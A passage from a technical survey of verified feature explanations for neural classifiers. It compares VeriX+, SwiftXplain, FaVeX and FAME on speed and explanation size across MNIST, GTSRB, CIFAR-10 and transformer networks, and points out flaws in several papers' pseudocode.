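Wu, Li and colleagues measured times and sizes on the image sets from their comparison of traversal orders, with the same radii of 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other images. Marabou answered the queries. The MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 networks had only 20 ReLU units each. The IMDB network classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its radius of 0.05 limits how far each freed word's vector can move.

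The next table gives the average time per explanation in seconds. The first column of times is for the original VeriX, and the others use the VeriX+ order. The last three columns also use confidence ranking, except for the two transformers, which have a single output and therefore no competing classes to rank.

| Network | VeriX, one by one | One by one with ranking | Binary search | QuickXplain |
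|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 92 | 71 | 28 | 32 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 439 | 296 | 42 | 47 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 615 | 438 | 150 | 196 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1,898 | 1,431 | 251 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 438 | 355 | 239 | 317 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,617 | 1,153 | 371 | 482 |
| TaxiNet, transformer | 749 | – | 378 | 405 |
| IMDB, transformer | 161 | – | 37 | 42 |

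Binary search was the fastest method on every network. On the image classifiers, it was 1.5 to 7 times as fast as testing features one by one in the same order. The gain was largest on the convolutional MNIST network, whose explanations contained 13% of the pixels, and smallest on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, whose explanations contained 45%.

On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, QuickXplain took less than half as long as one-by-one testing in the comparison described above, even though it averaged 985 calls, only slightly fewer than the 1,024 that one-by-one testing makes. The smaller number of queries therefore can't fully explain the speedup. A likely reason is that batching mostly removes successful queries, which have to rule out all nine competing classes over the whole range. The failing queries that remain can stop at the first counterexample.

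On TaxiNet, most of the gain came from changing the order in which features were tested. Binary search took 662 seconds with the VeriX order, only 12% less than one-by-one testing, but 378 seconds with the VeriX+ order. The IMDB average is less representative because it excludes reviews whose explanations had 50 or more words or word pieces, where batching helps least.

The explanation sizes below are averages, measured in pixels, or in words and word pieces for IMDB. One-by-one testing gives the same sizes as binary search.

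| Network | VeriX order, binary search | VeriX order, QuickXplain | VeriX+ order, binary search | VeriX+ order, QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 186.3 | 179.5 | 179.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 105.7 | 100.8 | 100.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 485.0 | 333.6 | 333.4 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 506.0 | 355.8 | 355.3 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 582.4 | 465.8 | 465.7 |
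| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 652.9 | 553.5 | 552.8 |
| TaxiNet, transformer | 150.2 | 150.2 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| IMDB, transformer | 20.0 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

QuickXplain partly compensates for a poor feature order. With the VeriX order, it shortened the GTSRB explanations by 8% and 11%. With the VeriX+ order, it saved less than one pixel on average and took 7% to 33% longer than binary search. The trade-off between size and time that Wu, Li and colleagues describe therefore matters only with the weaker VeriX order, because with the VeriX+ order binary search produces explanations almost as small in less time.

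The individual images shown in the paper had larger reductions in time and explanation size than the average. For one traffic sign, the full VeriX+ method cut the time from 703 to 49 seconds and the explanation from 276 to 117 pixels, reductions of 93% and 58%. On the same network, which the earlier version identifies as the fully connected one, the average reductions were 76% and 37%.

### When the verifier can answer "unknown"

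VeriX+ treats an "unknown" answer from the verifier as a failure. The explanation is therefore still sufficient, but a failed batch no longer implies that a counterexample exists. Bounds loosen as the freed range grows, so a large batch can fail even when each of its parts would pass alone and no input in that range changes the decision.

Consider a network with six features, all 0, a radius of 1 and the margin

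m = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s) + 0.5, where s = 0.05x₁ + 0.05x₂ + 0.45x₃ + 0.15x₄ + 0.15x₅ + 0.19x₆

The two units cancel, so the true margin is always 0.5 and a complete verifier frees every feature. IBP bounds the units separately, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.5 minus the sum of the free features' weights. This looseness adds up across features, like the reductions in the six-feature linear model above. Features 1, 2 and 3 each pass when tested alone, but freeing all three together gives a bound of −0.05.

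| Method, using IBP | Explanation |
|---|---|
| One by one | {3, 6} |
| Binary search | {3, 6} |
| QuickXplain, three features in each half | {1, 2, 3} |
| QuickXplain, first split after feature 2 | {3, 4} |

All four explanations are sufficient, but none is minimal, because the empty set is also sufficient. The program computed the last two the same way except for where it first split the list. With QuickXplain, how loose the bounds are affects both how many features stay fixed and which ones.

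Binary search still gives the same result as one-by-one testing here because IBP bounds never get looser when the range shrinks. Whenever IBP proves a batch, it can also prove every smaller query that one-by-one testing would make. A failed batch adds queries but doesn't change which features end up in the explanation.

CROWN bounds can get worse on a smaller range, as described earlier, so a batch can pass even though one of its features fails when tested alone. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − z + 0.5 with z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1. Both features start at 0. Feature 1 can move by 1 in either direction, and feature 2 can only increase, like the value of a black pixel. The true margin never drops below 0.5.

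If only feature 1 is free, z ranges over [−1.1, 0.9], so CROWN picks a slope of 0 and computes a bound of −0.4. If both features are free, z ranges over [−1.1, 1.9], so the slope is 1 and the bound is 0.5. One-by-one testing therefore keeps feature 1, whereas a batch query about both features frees them. QuickXplain also frees both if it splits them up. Feature 1 fails and feature 2 passes, then QuickXplain tests feature 1 again with feature 2 free, and this time it passes. A complete verifier would make this repeated query unnecessary.

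A time limit can have similar effects, since a solver may finish a large query but not a smaller one. The more common problem is wasted time. If a solver has 60 seconds per query, a failed batch can use the full minute without settling any feature. On networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs or more, De Palma and colleagues found that testing features one by one was usually faster than binary search, so their program switches to one-by-one testing after the first failure on a single feature.

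## Running queries in parallel and reusing earlier work

Batching lowers the number of queries, but the remaining ones still run one after another because each depends on which features the earlier ones freed. To save time, an algorithm can run several queries at once and combine their answers, or it can keep the sequence and reuse work from each query in the next.

### Which answers can be combined

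Suppose the algorithm has already freed a set A of features and now tests several others separately, each time freeing A and one further feature. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that the algorithm can keep every feature that proves necessary, but it cannot free all the passing features at once.

A counterexample for feature i changes only i and features from A, so any later query that frees i also allows it. Every feature with its own counterexample must therefore stay fixed for the rest of the run, and all such features can be kept together. This is also why the deletion algorithm needs only one pass.

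For the features that pass, one example is enough. In the linear model from the first section, the margin is 0.5, and features 1, 2 and 3 can lower it by up to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Features 1 and 2 each pass on their own, but freeing both lowers the margin to −0.1. One proof covers the inputs in which only feature 1 changes and the other covers those in which only feature 2 changes, but neither covers inputs in which both change. (The proof that Boumazouza and colleagues print for this half of the claim repeats the argument for keeping features, but the claim is correct.)

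Whether a feature is necessary depends on A. Once feature 1 is free in the linear model, features 2 and 3 both have counterexamples, so the algorithm can keep both at once. Neither belongs to the other minimal explanation, {1}.

Counterexamples can come from a quick attack instead of a verifier. Boumazouza and colleagues run one for each undecided feature and keep every feature for which it succeeds. They use the fast gradient sign method, which moves all the free features one step in the direction that makes a wrong decision more likely. If the attack fails, the feature remains undecided.

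### SwiftXplain

In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed SwiftXplain, a parallel algorithm with two stages. The first is a parallel version of dichotomic search, the method from the previous section that starts a new binary search after each feature it keeps.

The algorithm searches the list of undecided features for the position j where fixing the first j features guarantees the decision, but fixing only the first j − 1 does not. Features it has already kept stay fixed throughout. Once it finds j, it must keep feature j and can free all the features after it. Ordinary binary search tests one position at a time, whereas SwiftXplain tests as many positions at once as it has processors. With 16 features, four processors and j = 11, the search goes as follows.

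1. The processors test whether it is enough to fix the first 4, 8, 12 or 16 features. Fixing 8 is not enough and fixing 12 is, so j lies between 9 and 12.
2. They test 9, 10, 11 and 12. Fixing 10 is not enough and fixing 11 is, so j is 11.
3. The algorithm keeps feature 11, frees features 12 to 16 and starts again on features 1 to 10.

This takes two rounds instead of four successive queries. With 784 pixels and 60 processors, it also takes two rounds, while binary search takes about ten queries. The program cancels queries as soon as their answers follow from others. For example, if fixing 12 features is enough, so is fixing 16. Freeing features 12 to 16 together is sound because a single query proved the decision with all of them free.

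Even with unlimited processors, this stage needs at least one round for every feature it keeps, which is slow when explanations are long. SwiftXplain therefore switches methods once fewer than three quarters of the features are undecided.

1. Take the last q undecided features, where q is the number of processors, and test each one separately while the other undecided features stay fixed.
2. If every test produces a counterexample, keep all q features.
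3. Otherwise, pick one of the features that passed at random, free it, and repeat.

Because of this asymmetry, a round can keep up to q features but free only one. If any feature in a round passes, the printed algorithm discards that round's counterexamples, although it could use them to keep the corresponding features immediately. In the linear model with feature 2 free, for example, feature 1 fails with a margin of −0.1 and feature 3 passes with a margin of 0.1. SwiftXplain frees feature 3 and then tests feature 1 again, although it could have settled both in the same round.

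Izza and colleagues compared SwiftXplain with one-by-one testing on 25 randomly chosen images per network, from MNIST (28 × 28 pixels) and GTSRB (32 × 32 pixels). Both methods used the VeriX order and MN-BaB, a complete verifier, with one processor core per query. SwiftXplain had 60 cores, while one-by-one testing had two, one for the verifier and one for the main program. The time limit was four hours per image.

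| Network | Pixels in explanation | One by one | SwiftXplain | Rounds | Second-stage rounds that kept all tested pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, fully connected | 447 | 63 s | 12 s | 54 | 77% |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 313 | 65 s | 16 s | 74 | 40% |
| GTSRB, large convolutional | 174 | over 4 h | 4,449 s | 45 | 33% |
| MNIST, small fully connected | 180 | 220 s | 85 s | 111 | 16% |
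| MNIST, fully connected | 229 | 151 s | 137 s | 183 | 12% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 116 | over 4 h | 5,133 s | 52 | 21% |

On the four networks where both methods finished, SwiftXplain was 1.1 to 5.2 times as fast with 30 times as many cores. The number of successive steps fell by a much larger factor, from 1,024 queries to 54 rounds on the fully connected GTSRB network. But a round there took 0.23 seconds on average, compared with 0.06 for a single query, probably because a round can't end until the slowest query it depends on has finished.

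The gain was smallest on the larger of the two fully connected MNIST networks, where 88% of the second-stage rounds freed a single pixel and kept none. Using the discarded counterexamples would probably help most on that network. The benefit was clearest on the two networks where one-by-one testing did not finish any image in four hours. SwiftXplain explained every image on both, averaging 74 minutes per image on one and 86 on the other.

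### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. The linear model has two, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Changing either pair can lower the margin of 0.5 by 0.6, while changing a single feature can lower it by at most 0.4. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every ordinary explanation. The linear model's ordinary explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. The hitting-set algorithm for minimum explanations relies on this relationship between contrastive and ordinary explanations.

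*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) adapts SwiftXplain to this task as SwiftCXp, which starts with all features free and fixes as many as it can while some counterexample remains. This reverses the asymmetry, so proofs for several features can be combined but counterexamples cannot. In the linear model, the verifier can prove that the decision holds when feature 1 is fixed and the other two are free. The decision then also holds when more features are fixed, so every contrastive explanation must contain feature 1. Fixing only feature 2 leaves a counterexample that changes features 1 and 3, and fixing only feature 3 leaves one that changes features 1 and 2, but fixing both leaves none.

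Incomplete verifiers are better suited to this task than to ordinary explanations, because propagated bounds can prove that a feature is necessary and a simple attack can show that it is not. For ordinary explanations, proving necessity requires a counterexample, which bounds alone cannot provide.

When its first query returns a counterexample, SwiftCXp also immediately fixes every pixel that has the same value in the counterexample as in the original image. This left 49% to 72% of the pixels to be tested on three MNIST networks, but it hardly helped on the two GTSRB networks, where 99% remained.

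Izza and Marques-Silva ran SwiftCXp on 60 cores, 30 of them for queries, and compared it with sequential dichotomic search. On three of the five networks, the sequential search exceeded four hours on every image, while SwiftCXp took 18, 68 and 933 seconds on average. The averages were close on the other two networks, both on MNIST. SwiftCXp took 588 seconds and the sequential search 611 on one, and they took 91 and 75 seconds respectively on the other. The sequential search ran out of time on 20% of the images for one of these two networks and 35% for the other. Its averages evidently exclude those images, so they understate its running time.

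More processors cannot fully explain the large differences. On the small convolutional GTSRB network, 30 processes running for 18 seconds use nine minutes of processor time, while the sequential search had not finished after four hours. The sequential search probably got stuck on a few very hard queries that SwiftCXp either never made or cancelled.

### FaVeX's three time-saving devices

SwiftXplain starts every query from scratch. Izza and colleagues list this as a limitation of their prototype and expect that reusing work between queries would save time, as it does in solvers for logical formulas. FaVeX, by De Palma and colleagues, does reuse work between queries. It runs its queries in sequence and uses parallel hardware within each one.

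**Switching to single tests.** FaVeX starts with binary search along the traversal order. Its first query frees all the features in the list, and it then splits each batch that fails in half. A batch query gets a tenth of the time limit of a single-feature query, for example 6 seconds instead of 60. Once a single-feature query fails because of a counterexample or a timeout, FaVeX tests the remaining features one by one.

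The reason for the switch is that a good order should leave few long runs of unnecessary features after the first failure. Switching can save queries, but it also risks adding them. With 16 features, one-by-one testing always takes 16 queries.

| Features that must stay fixed | Binary search throughout | With the switch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| only the last | 9 | 9 |
| the last four | 11 | 10 |
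| all | 31 | 20 |
| only the first | 9 | 20 |

These counts differ slightly from those for VeriX+, whose binary search starts with the first half of the list. The switch limits wasted batch queries when many features must stay fixed. But if a single necessary feature comes early in the order, FaVeX loses the benefit of batching for all the features after it.

**Reusing the leaves of branch and bound.** Consecutive queries usually differ by only one free feature, so the verifier tends to split on the same ReLUs each time. FaVeX stores the leaves of the search tree, the parts that the verifier did not split further, and starts the next query from them. In the earlier breast-cancer example, the verifier split on the sign of one hidden unit and then split the negative part on the sign of another, which left three parts. When the next query also freed feature 9, the verifier started from those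 three parts.

This is sound because the three parts cover every combination of signs for the two units, whatever the range of the inputs. The verifier only has to recompute the bounds for the wider range. A tree with L leaves also has L − 1 inner parts, which the verifier bounded without success before splitting. Starting from the leaves skips these inner parts, which avoids almost half of the bound calculations if the same splits still suffice.

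The idea comes from IVAN, a system that reuses search trees when verifying slightly modified versions of one network. FaVeX discards the leaves when there are too many, and it never starts from the leaves of a query that timed out. Excluding timed-out queries also avoids an error in the printed algorithm, which on a timeout stores the parts still waiting but not the one being processed. A later proof based on those leaves could miss a counterexample in the missing part.

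**Searching along the new feature only.** Every feature in a minimal explanation needs a counterexample, so finding counterexamples quickly matters as much as finding proofs. FaVeX handles each single-feature query as follows.

1. Run the verifier's usual ten-step gradient attack over the whole freed range.
2. If it fails, take the end point of the previous query's search, which is the input closest to a different decision that the search could find. Hold the previously freed features at their values there.
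3. Vary only the newly freed feature, running 128 ten-step attacks in parallel. The starting points include both ends of the feature's interval and random values in between.
4. If none of them changes the decision, start branch and bound.

In the linear model, suppose feature 1 is free and the previous search ended with feature 1 at its worst value, where the margin is 0.1. When FaVeX tests feature 2, it keeps feature 1 at that value and changes only feature 2, which lowers the margin to −0.1. This restricted attack misses counterexamples that require different values for the earlier features, but branch and bound can still find them.

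Leaf reuse and the restricted attack both need the result of an earlier query, so they are hard to combine with SwiftXplain, which starts all the queries in a round together. Those queries could share only the results of earlier rounds.

### What each device saves

De Palma and colleagues added the techniques one at a time to plain binary search, keeping the verifier fixed throughout and the traversal order fixed for each dataset. They also reran one-by-one testing and binary search on this verifier, so the slower verifier used by VeriX and VeriX+ does not explain the differences. Each run used one GPU and six CPU cores. As in their comparison of traversal orders, the averages cover 100 images for the small networks but only ten and three for the two large ones. For the large networks, the times are for verifier-optimal explanations, a variant in which features with unanswered queries remain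 free in later queries.

The table gives the average time per explanation in seconds. Each column from leaf reuse onwards includes the devices to its left.

| Network | Dataset | One by one | Binary search | + leaf reuse | + restricted attack | + switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10 units | MNIST | 183 | 65 | – | 26 | 21 |
| 2 × 10 units | GTSRB | 518 | 345 | – | 56 | 26 |
| 2 × 50 units | MNIST | 243 | 146 | – | 58 | 48 |
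| 2 × 50 units | GTSRB | 688 | 477 | 275 | 55 | 30 |
| 2 × 50 units | CIFAR-10 | 468 | 198 | 111 | 25 | 14 |
| 25,000 ReLUs | MNIST | 1,165 | 1,027 | 1,041 | 728 | 613 |
| 25,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,374 | 1,334 | 1,151 |
| 230,000 ReLUs | MNIST | 7,980 | 9,165 | 9,116 | 5,407 | 4,447 |
| 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 8,231 | 8,305 | 6,533 |

The dashes mark cases in which the verifier calls a mixed-integer solver before any split, so there are no leaves to reuse.

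On the small networks, the complete system was 3 to 16 times as fast as binary search, and the explanations were practically the same size with every method. Leaf reuse cut the time by 42% and 44% in the two cases where it applied, roughly as expected from skipping the inner parts of the tree. The restricted attack usually saved the most time. On GTSRB with the 2 × 50 network, it saved 220 seconds per image. Explanations there had 287 features on average, so the saving was about 0.8 seconds for each feature that needed a counterexample.

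On the large networks, binary search was slower than one-by-one testing in three of four cases. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the explanations, which makes most batches fail, so the search has to test features individually almost everywhere. The figures fit this. If each pixel counts as one feature, binary search was faster wherever the explanation contained up to about a third of the image, and slower where it contained 45%, 58% and 72%.

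Size cannot be the only reason, though, because binary search was three times as fast as one-by-one testing on VeriX+'s convolutional CIFAR-10 network, even though explanations for that network contained 54% of the pixels. The network had only 20 ReLUs, so failing queries could end quickly. On a large network, failing queries can run until the time limit instead. This also explains why switching to single tests was the only technique that saved time in all four cases, by 14% to 21%.

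Leaf reuse changed the times on the large networks by less than 2% in either direction. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many ReLUs, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next. Timeouts are another likely reason, because FaVeX does not reuse leaves from queries that end without an answer, and about 300 queries per image ended that way on the largest MNIST network. An inherited split that no longer helps adds work, because the verifier has to prove both sides of it. Storing more leaves therefore saves time on small networks but adds time on large ones. Removing the limit of 25 leaves cut FaVeX's time from 41 to 30 seconds on GTSRB with the 2 × 50 network, but raised it from 613 to 786 seconds on MNIST with the 25,000-ReLU network.

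The restricted attack still helped on MNIST. With the largest network, it raised the number of features with a counterexample from 151 to 196 per image and lowered the number of undecided features from 305 to 260. An undecided feature can take the full 60 seconds, so having 45 fewer would account for about 2,700 of the 3,700 seconds saved. On CIFAR-10, the same attack found only one or two more counterexamples per image and barely changed the running time, presumably because the ordinary attack had already found nearly all the counterexamples an attack could find.

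De Palma and colleagues added each technique on top of the earlier ones, so their results do not show how one-by-one testing would perform with only the restricted attack. On the large networks, where binary search and leaf reuse help little or not at all, this simpler combination might be nearly as fast as the full system.

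## Freeing a whole batch from one set of linear bounds

The methods described so far use only the verifier's verdict on each query. A CROWN calculation also produces a linear function that lies below the margin, and its weights bound how much each feature can lower the margin. FAME, the method by Boumazouza and colleagues, uses these weights to pick a large batch of features and prove that the decision holds when all of them vary together.

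### The certificate

For each competing class i, let mᵢ(x′) be the predicted class's score minus the score of class i. CROWN supplies weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ such that, over the range of inputs it was run on,

mᵢ(x′) ≥ wᵢ·x′ + bᵢ

The value of the right-hand side at the actual input is the budget for class i. The cost of feature j is the most that changing this feature can lower the right-hand side:

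Bᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ,  cᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ|·ε

The cost is smaller if the feature cannot move by the full ε in the harmful direction. For a colour pixel, it is the sum of the costs of the three colour values. FAME may free a batch A if the costs fit within the budget of every competing class:

Σ cᵢⱼ < Bᵢ for every i, with the sum over the features j in A

This is sound because the predicted class keeps the highest score at any input x′ in the range that differs from x only in features from A. Moving from x to x′ changes the right-hand side by the sum of wᵢⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) over A. Each term is at least −cᵢⱼ, so mᵢ(x′) ≥ Bᵢ − Σ cᵢⱼ > 0 for every competing class i.

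The linear function lies below the margin for every combination of values of the features in A, so this proof, unlike separate proofs for single features, covers all of them at once, however they interact inside the network.

Boumazouza and colleagues write the condition with the signs reversed and accept a batch whose total contribution exactly equals the limit. In that case, the bound allows a tie between two classes, so the strict inequality is safer.

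In the linear model from the first section, the margin at the actual input is 0.5, and freeing features 1, 2 and 3 can lower it by up to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Features 2 and 3 can be freed together because they lower it by at most 0.4 in total, so one calculation yields the explanation {1}. For the four-unit network with all three features free, CROWN's lower bound on the margin is x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.25. This bound is 0.25 at the actual input, and freeing the features can lower it by up to 0, 1 and 0.5, so only feature 1 can be freed. The explanation is {2, 3}, the same as when the features are tested one by one with CROWN. The true margin at the actual input is 0.75, and the bound is 0.5 lower because of the approximation error from the two copies of ReLU(x₃).

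The certificate uses only a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so it also works for whole-number features. If a feature may be 1 or 4 but not 2 or 3, the bounds must cover the interval from 1 to 4, which is sound but may make them looser than necessary.

### Choosing the batch

Finding the largest batch is a knapsack problem because each feature uses up part of every competing class's budget. With two classes, taking the features that use the least budget first is optimal, but with more classes the problem is NP-hard. A mixed-integer solver can handle moderately sized problems, but FAME normally uses a greedy rule.

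1. Divide each cost cᵢⱼ by the budget Bᵢ to get the share of that budget the feature would use.
2. Score each feature by its largest share across the competing classes.
3. Go through the features from the lowest score to the highest, and add each one that still fits within every budget.

The paper illustrates the rule with three features and two competing classes, whose budgets are 10 and 20.

| Feature | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Shares | Score |
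|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 and 0.15 | 0.3 |

Feature 3 has the lowest score, so the greedy rule adds it first. The paper stops there, but the same rule gives the remaining steps. Adding feature 1 brings the totals to 5 and 11, which fit both budgets. Adding feature 2 as well would bring them to 12 and 15, which exceeds the first budget, so feature 2 stays fixed. No batch of three fits, so the greedy rule has found a largest batch. Features 2 and 3 together would total exactly 10 for class 1, which the paper's condition accepts and the strict condition rejects.

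The greedy rule can miss the largest batch. Suppose there are two classes, each with a budget of 10. Feature 1 uses 5 of each budget, feature 2 uses 6 of the first only, and feature 3 uses 6 of the second only. The rule selects feature 1 first, which leaves 5 in each budget, so neither of the other features fits. Selecting features 2 and 3 would have freed two features instead of one.

### Limiting how many features vary at once

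If CROWN lets every feature vary, the bounds may be too loose to free anything. The network from the section on testing order shows this. Its margin is

m = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1) − 0.1·(x₂ + x₃)

with all features at 0 and a radius of 1. When all three vary, the input of each ReLU ranges over [−3, 1], and CROWN replaces each output by the upper line (z + 3)/4. At the actual input, both ReLUs output 0 but both lines equal 0.5. The budget is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and no feature fits, even one with a cost of zero.

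FAME therefore runs CROWN on a smaller range, in which each feature may still change by up to ε, but at most m features (a whole number, not the margin) may change at once. With m = 1, neither ReLU's input can exceed 0, so both ReLUs are stable and output 0. The budget rises to 0.5, and the costs are 0, 0.1 and 0.1.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, explain how to calculate bounds over such a range. A linear function reaches its minimum when the m features that can lower it most change and the others keep their values, so its lower bound is its value at the actual input minus those m reductions. In their example, a hidden unit computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, its value at the actual input is 3.95, and the three features can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three may change, the lower bound is −12. If at most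 two may change, it is −10.6. Applying the same rule at every unit raises the lower bound on the network's output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output is never negative. The calculation takes about as long as the ordinary one.

The restriction is sound as long as the batch has at most m features, because an input that changes only those features changes at most m and so lies in the range that the bounds cover. The proof fails for a larger batch. The printed version of FAME's greedy algorithm has a small mistake. It checks that the batch has at most m features before adding the next one, so the final batch can have m + 1. With m = 1, the algorithm could free features 1 and 2 of the network above, whose combined cost is only 0.1, but the margin falls to −0.6 when both equal 1. The check should require fewer than m features before each addition.

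Increasing m allows larger batches but loosens the bounds, which may leave no budget to fill. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested counting only the largest costs in robustness proofs for random sets of up to 200 pixels, of which at most six could change at once. This never lowered the success rate, and it helped most when few pixels could change or the set was large.

Their results also show the approach's limits. When any single pixel could take any value, the bounds verified 94 of 97 robust images for one fully connected MNIST network, but none of 94 for a large convolutional one. They also verified none for any clothing-image or CIFAR-10 network. FAME's radii are much smaller, but on a difficult enough network, even m = 1 may leave no budget.

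### Repeated rounds

After freeing one batch, FAME computes new bounds and looks for another.

1. For each m from 1 to the number of features still fixed, run CROWN on the range in which all the freed features and at most m others may vary.
2. For each m, use the greedy rule to choose a batch of at most m further features.
3. Free the largest of these batches.
4. Repeat until no value of m yields a batch.

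Boumazouza and colleagues attribute the benefit to the range becoming smaller once a batch is free. It is smaller than a range in which any set of the same total size may vary, because the freed features are now known. But it is not smaller than the first round's range with the same m, because the freed features vary in addition to the m others.

Features freed in earlier rounds still use part of the budget, so every later round must count them, using amounts recalculated from the new bounds. In the linear model, features 2 and 3 together use 0.4 of the 0.5 budget, which leaves too little for feature 1, which needs 0.4. The printed algorithm starts each round with an empty batch and counts only new features. It would therefore compare feature 1's 0.4 with the full 0.5 and free it, although the lowest margin would then be −0.3. The paper's correctness proof applies the certificate to the whole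 freed set, so this is probably an error in the pseudocode and not in the method.

For an MNIST image, the first round as printed takes up to 784 bound calculations, one for each m. That is as many as testing the features one by one with CROWN, but the calculations within a round do not depend on each other and can run in parallel.

### Testing the remaining features

When the rounds stop, FAME tests the remaining features individually. Each test uses a new CROWN calculation in which all the freed features can vary too. The main text describes this step as VeriX+'s binary search with CROWN in place of Marabou, but the pseudocode tests one feature at a time and returns to the start of the list after each success. In the worst case, an image with 784 pixels would take 307,720 calculations, though according to the paper the number should be far lower in practice.

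Retesting can help because, as described earlier, a feature that fails with CROWN may pass once others are free. The paper's appendix makes a related claim, that two features can each fail the certificate alone but pass it together. In its example, each feature's cost exceeds the budget but the sum of the two costs does not, which is possible only if the costs are negative. The paper's definition rules out negative costs, since a feature can always stay at its actual value and lower nothing. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also state that their version of the costs cannot be negative. Therefore, with one set of bounds, if a batch passes, every subset of it must pass too.

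The claim can still be true if CROWN computes new bounds for each test, since its slopes may then change. Suppose the margin is

ReLU(z) − z + 0.3, where z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6

and both features start at 0 and can only increase, by up to 1. CROWN's bound is −0.1 if only one feature is free (slope 0) and 0.3 if both are (slope 1). Each feature fails alone, but the pair passes.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that this switch between slopes means a small change in a unit's input bounds can change the output bounds a lot. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) treats the switch as a discontinuity in CROWN. Batches can therefore free features that no sequence of single tests would free.

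### Exact refinement

An optional second phase looks for features that remain in the explanation only because CROWN's bounds are loose. FAME first runs the quick attacks described in the previous section to identify features that must stay fixed. VeriX+ then tests the undecided features with Marabou, which can free some of them.

The attacks come last because, unlike bounds, they tend to work better when many features are free and there are more inputs to choose from.

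### Measured sizes and times

Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on four networks that Wu, Li and colleagues had trained for VeriX+. Each network has only 20 ReLUs, and all of FAME's published results come from these four, except for a test on a small residual network. The radius was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. Of the 100 images per dataset, the averages include only those whose decision could change within the radius. All runs used an Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory. FAME used DECOMON to compute its bounds, and VeriX+ used Marabou to solve its queries.

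The table gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time. FAME's results are for the greedy rule.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME with exact refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 448 in 0.35 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 190 in 0.51 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
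| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 243 in 0.97 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 379 in 1.35 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138 s |

Without exact refinement, FAME had its largest speedup on the convolutional GTSRB network, where it was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and produced explanations that were 5% smaller. It was about ten times as fast on two of the other networks and 1.6 times as fast on the fully connected MNIST network. With exact refinement, most of the speedup disappeared except on the fully connected GTSRB network, where FAME was still six times as fast.

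The greedy rule produces explanations almost as small as the mixed-integer solver's. In a single round, it left six to nine more features in the explanation on average and was 9 to 13 times as fast. Over repeated rounds, the difference was at most five features. The greedy rule gave the smaller explanations on both MNIST networks, so freeing the largest possible batch in each round evidently does not always lead to the smallest explanation.

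Boumazouza and colleagues report consistent gains over VeriX+ in both size and time, but the size results on the fully connected GTSRB network contradict this, with 333 features in FAME's explanations and 313 in VeriX+'s. The paper says that FAME's explanations can be larger when the batches fail and it has to fall back on single tests with CROWN instead of Marabou. Loose bounds cannot be the reason here, because Marabou found almost nothing more to free in the exact refinement. FAME more likely freed the wrong features early on and ended at a larger explanation, as happens with a poor testing order.

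Another oddity in the same row is that FAME's explanations grew from 243 features after one round to 333 after repeated rounds. The first of the repeated rounds tries every m, so it should free at least as many features as the single round, and later rounds can only free more. The two columns must differ in the images or the settings, but the paper does not explain how. If the 243 is correct, the single round took under a second and gave much smaller explanations than either VeriX+ or the full method.

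### How strong the VeriX+ baseline is

The size comparison on MNIST also depends on which VeriX+ results one uses. Wu, Li and colleagues had reported much smaller explanations than those in the rerun, although the networks, radii, search method and type of testing order were the same.

| Network | VeriX+, original results | VeriX+, FAME's rerun | FAME with exact refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 180 | 280 | 224 |
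| MNIST, convolutional | 101 | 160 | 114 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 334 | 313 | 333 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 356 | 338 | 322 |

Compared with the original results, FAME's explanations are larger on both MNIST networks, practically the same size on the fully connected GTSRB network and 9% smaller on the convolutional one. On its own, a slower computer would make explanations larger only if queries ran out of time. The two experiments may have used different images or computed the testing order differently, so neither comparison is conclusive. The evidence that FAME saves time is stronger than the evidence that it finds smaller explanations.

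The two systems use different verifiers, so even the times do not show how much the batches contribute. FAME without exact refinement uses only CROWN, while VeriX+ calls an exact solver for every query. Comparing FAME with VeriX+'s binary search using CROWN would test the batches more fairly, but the table has no column for that.

### The measured distance to minimality

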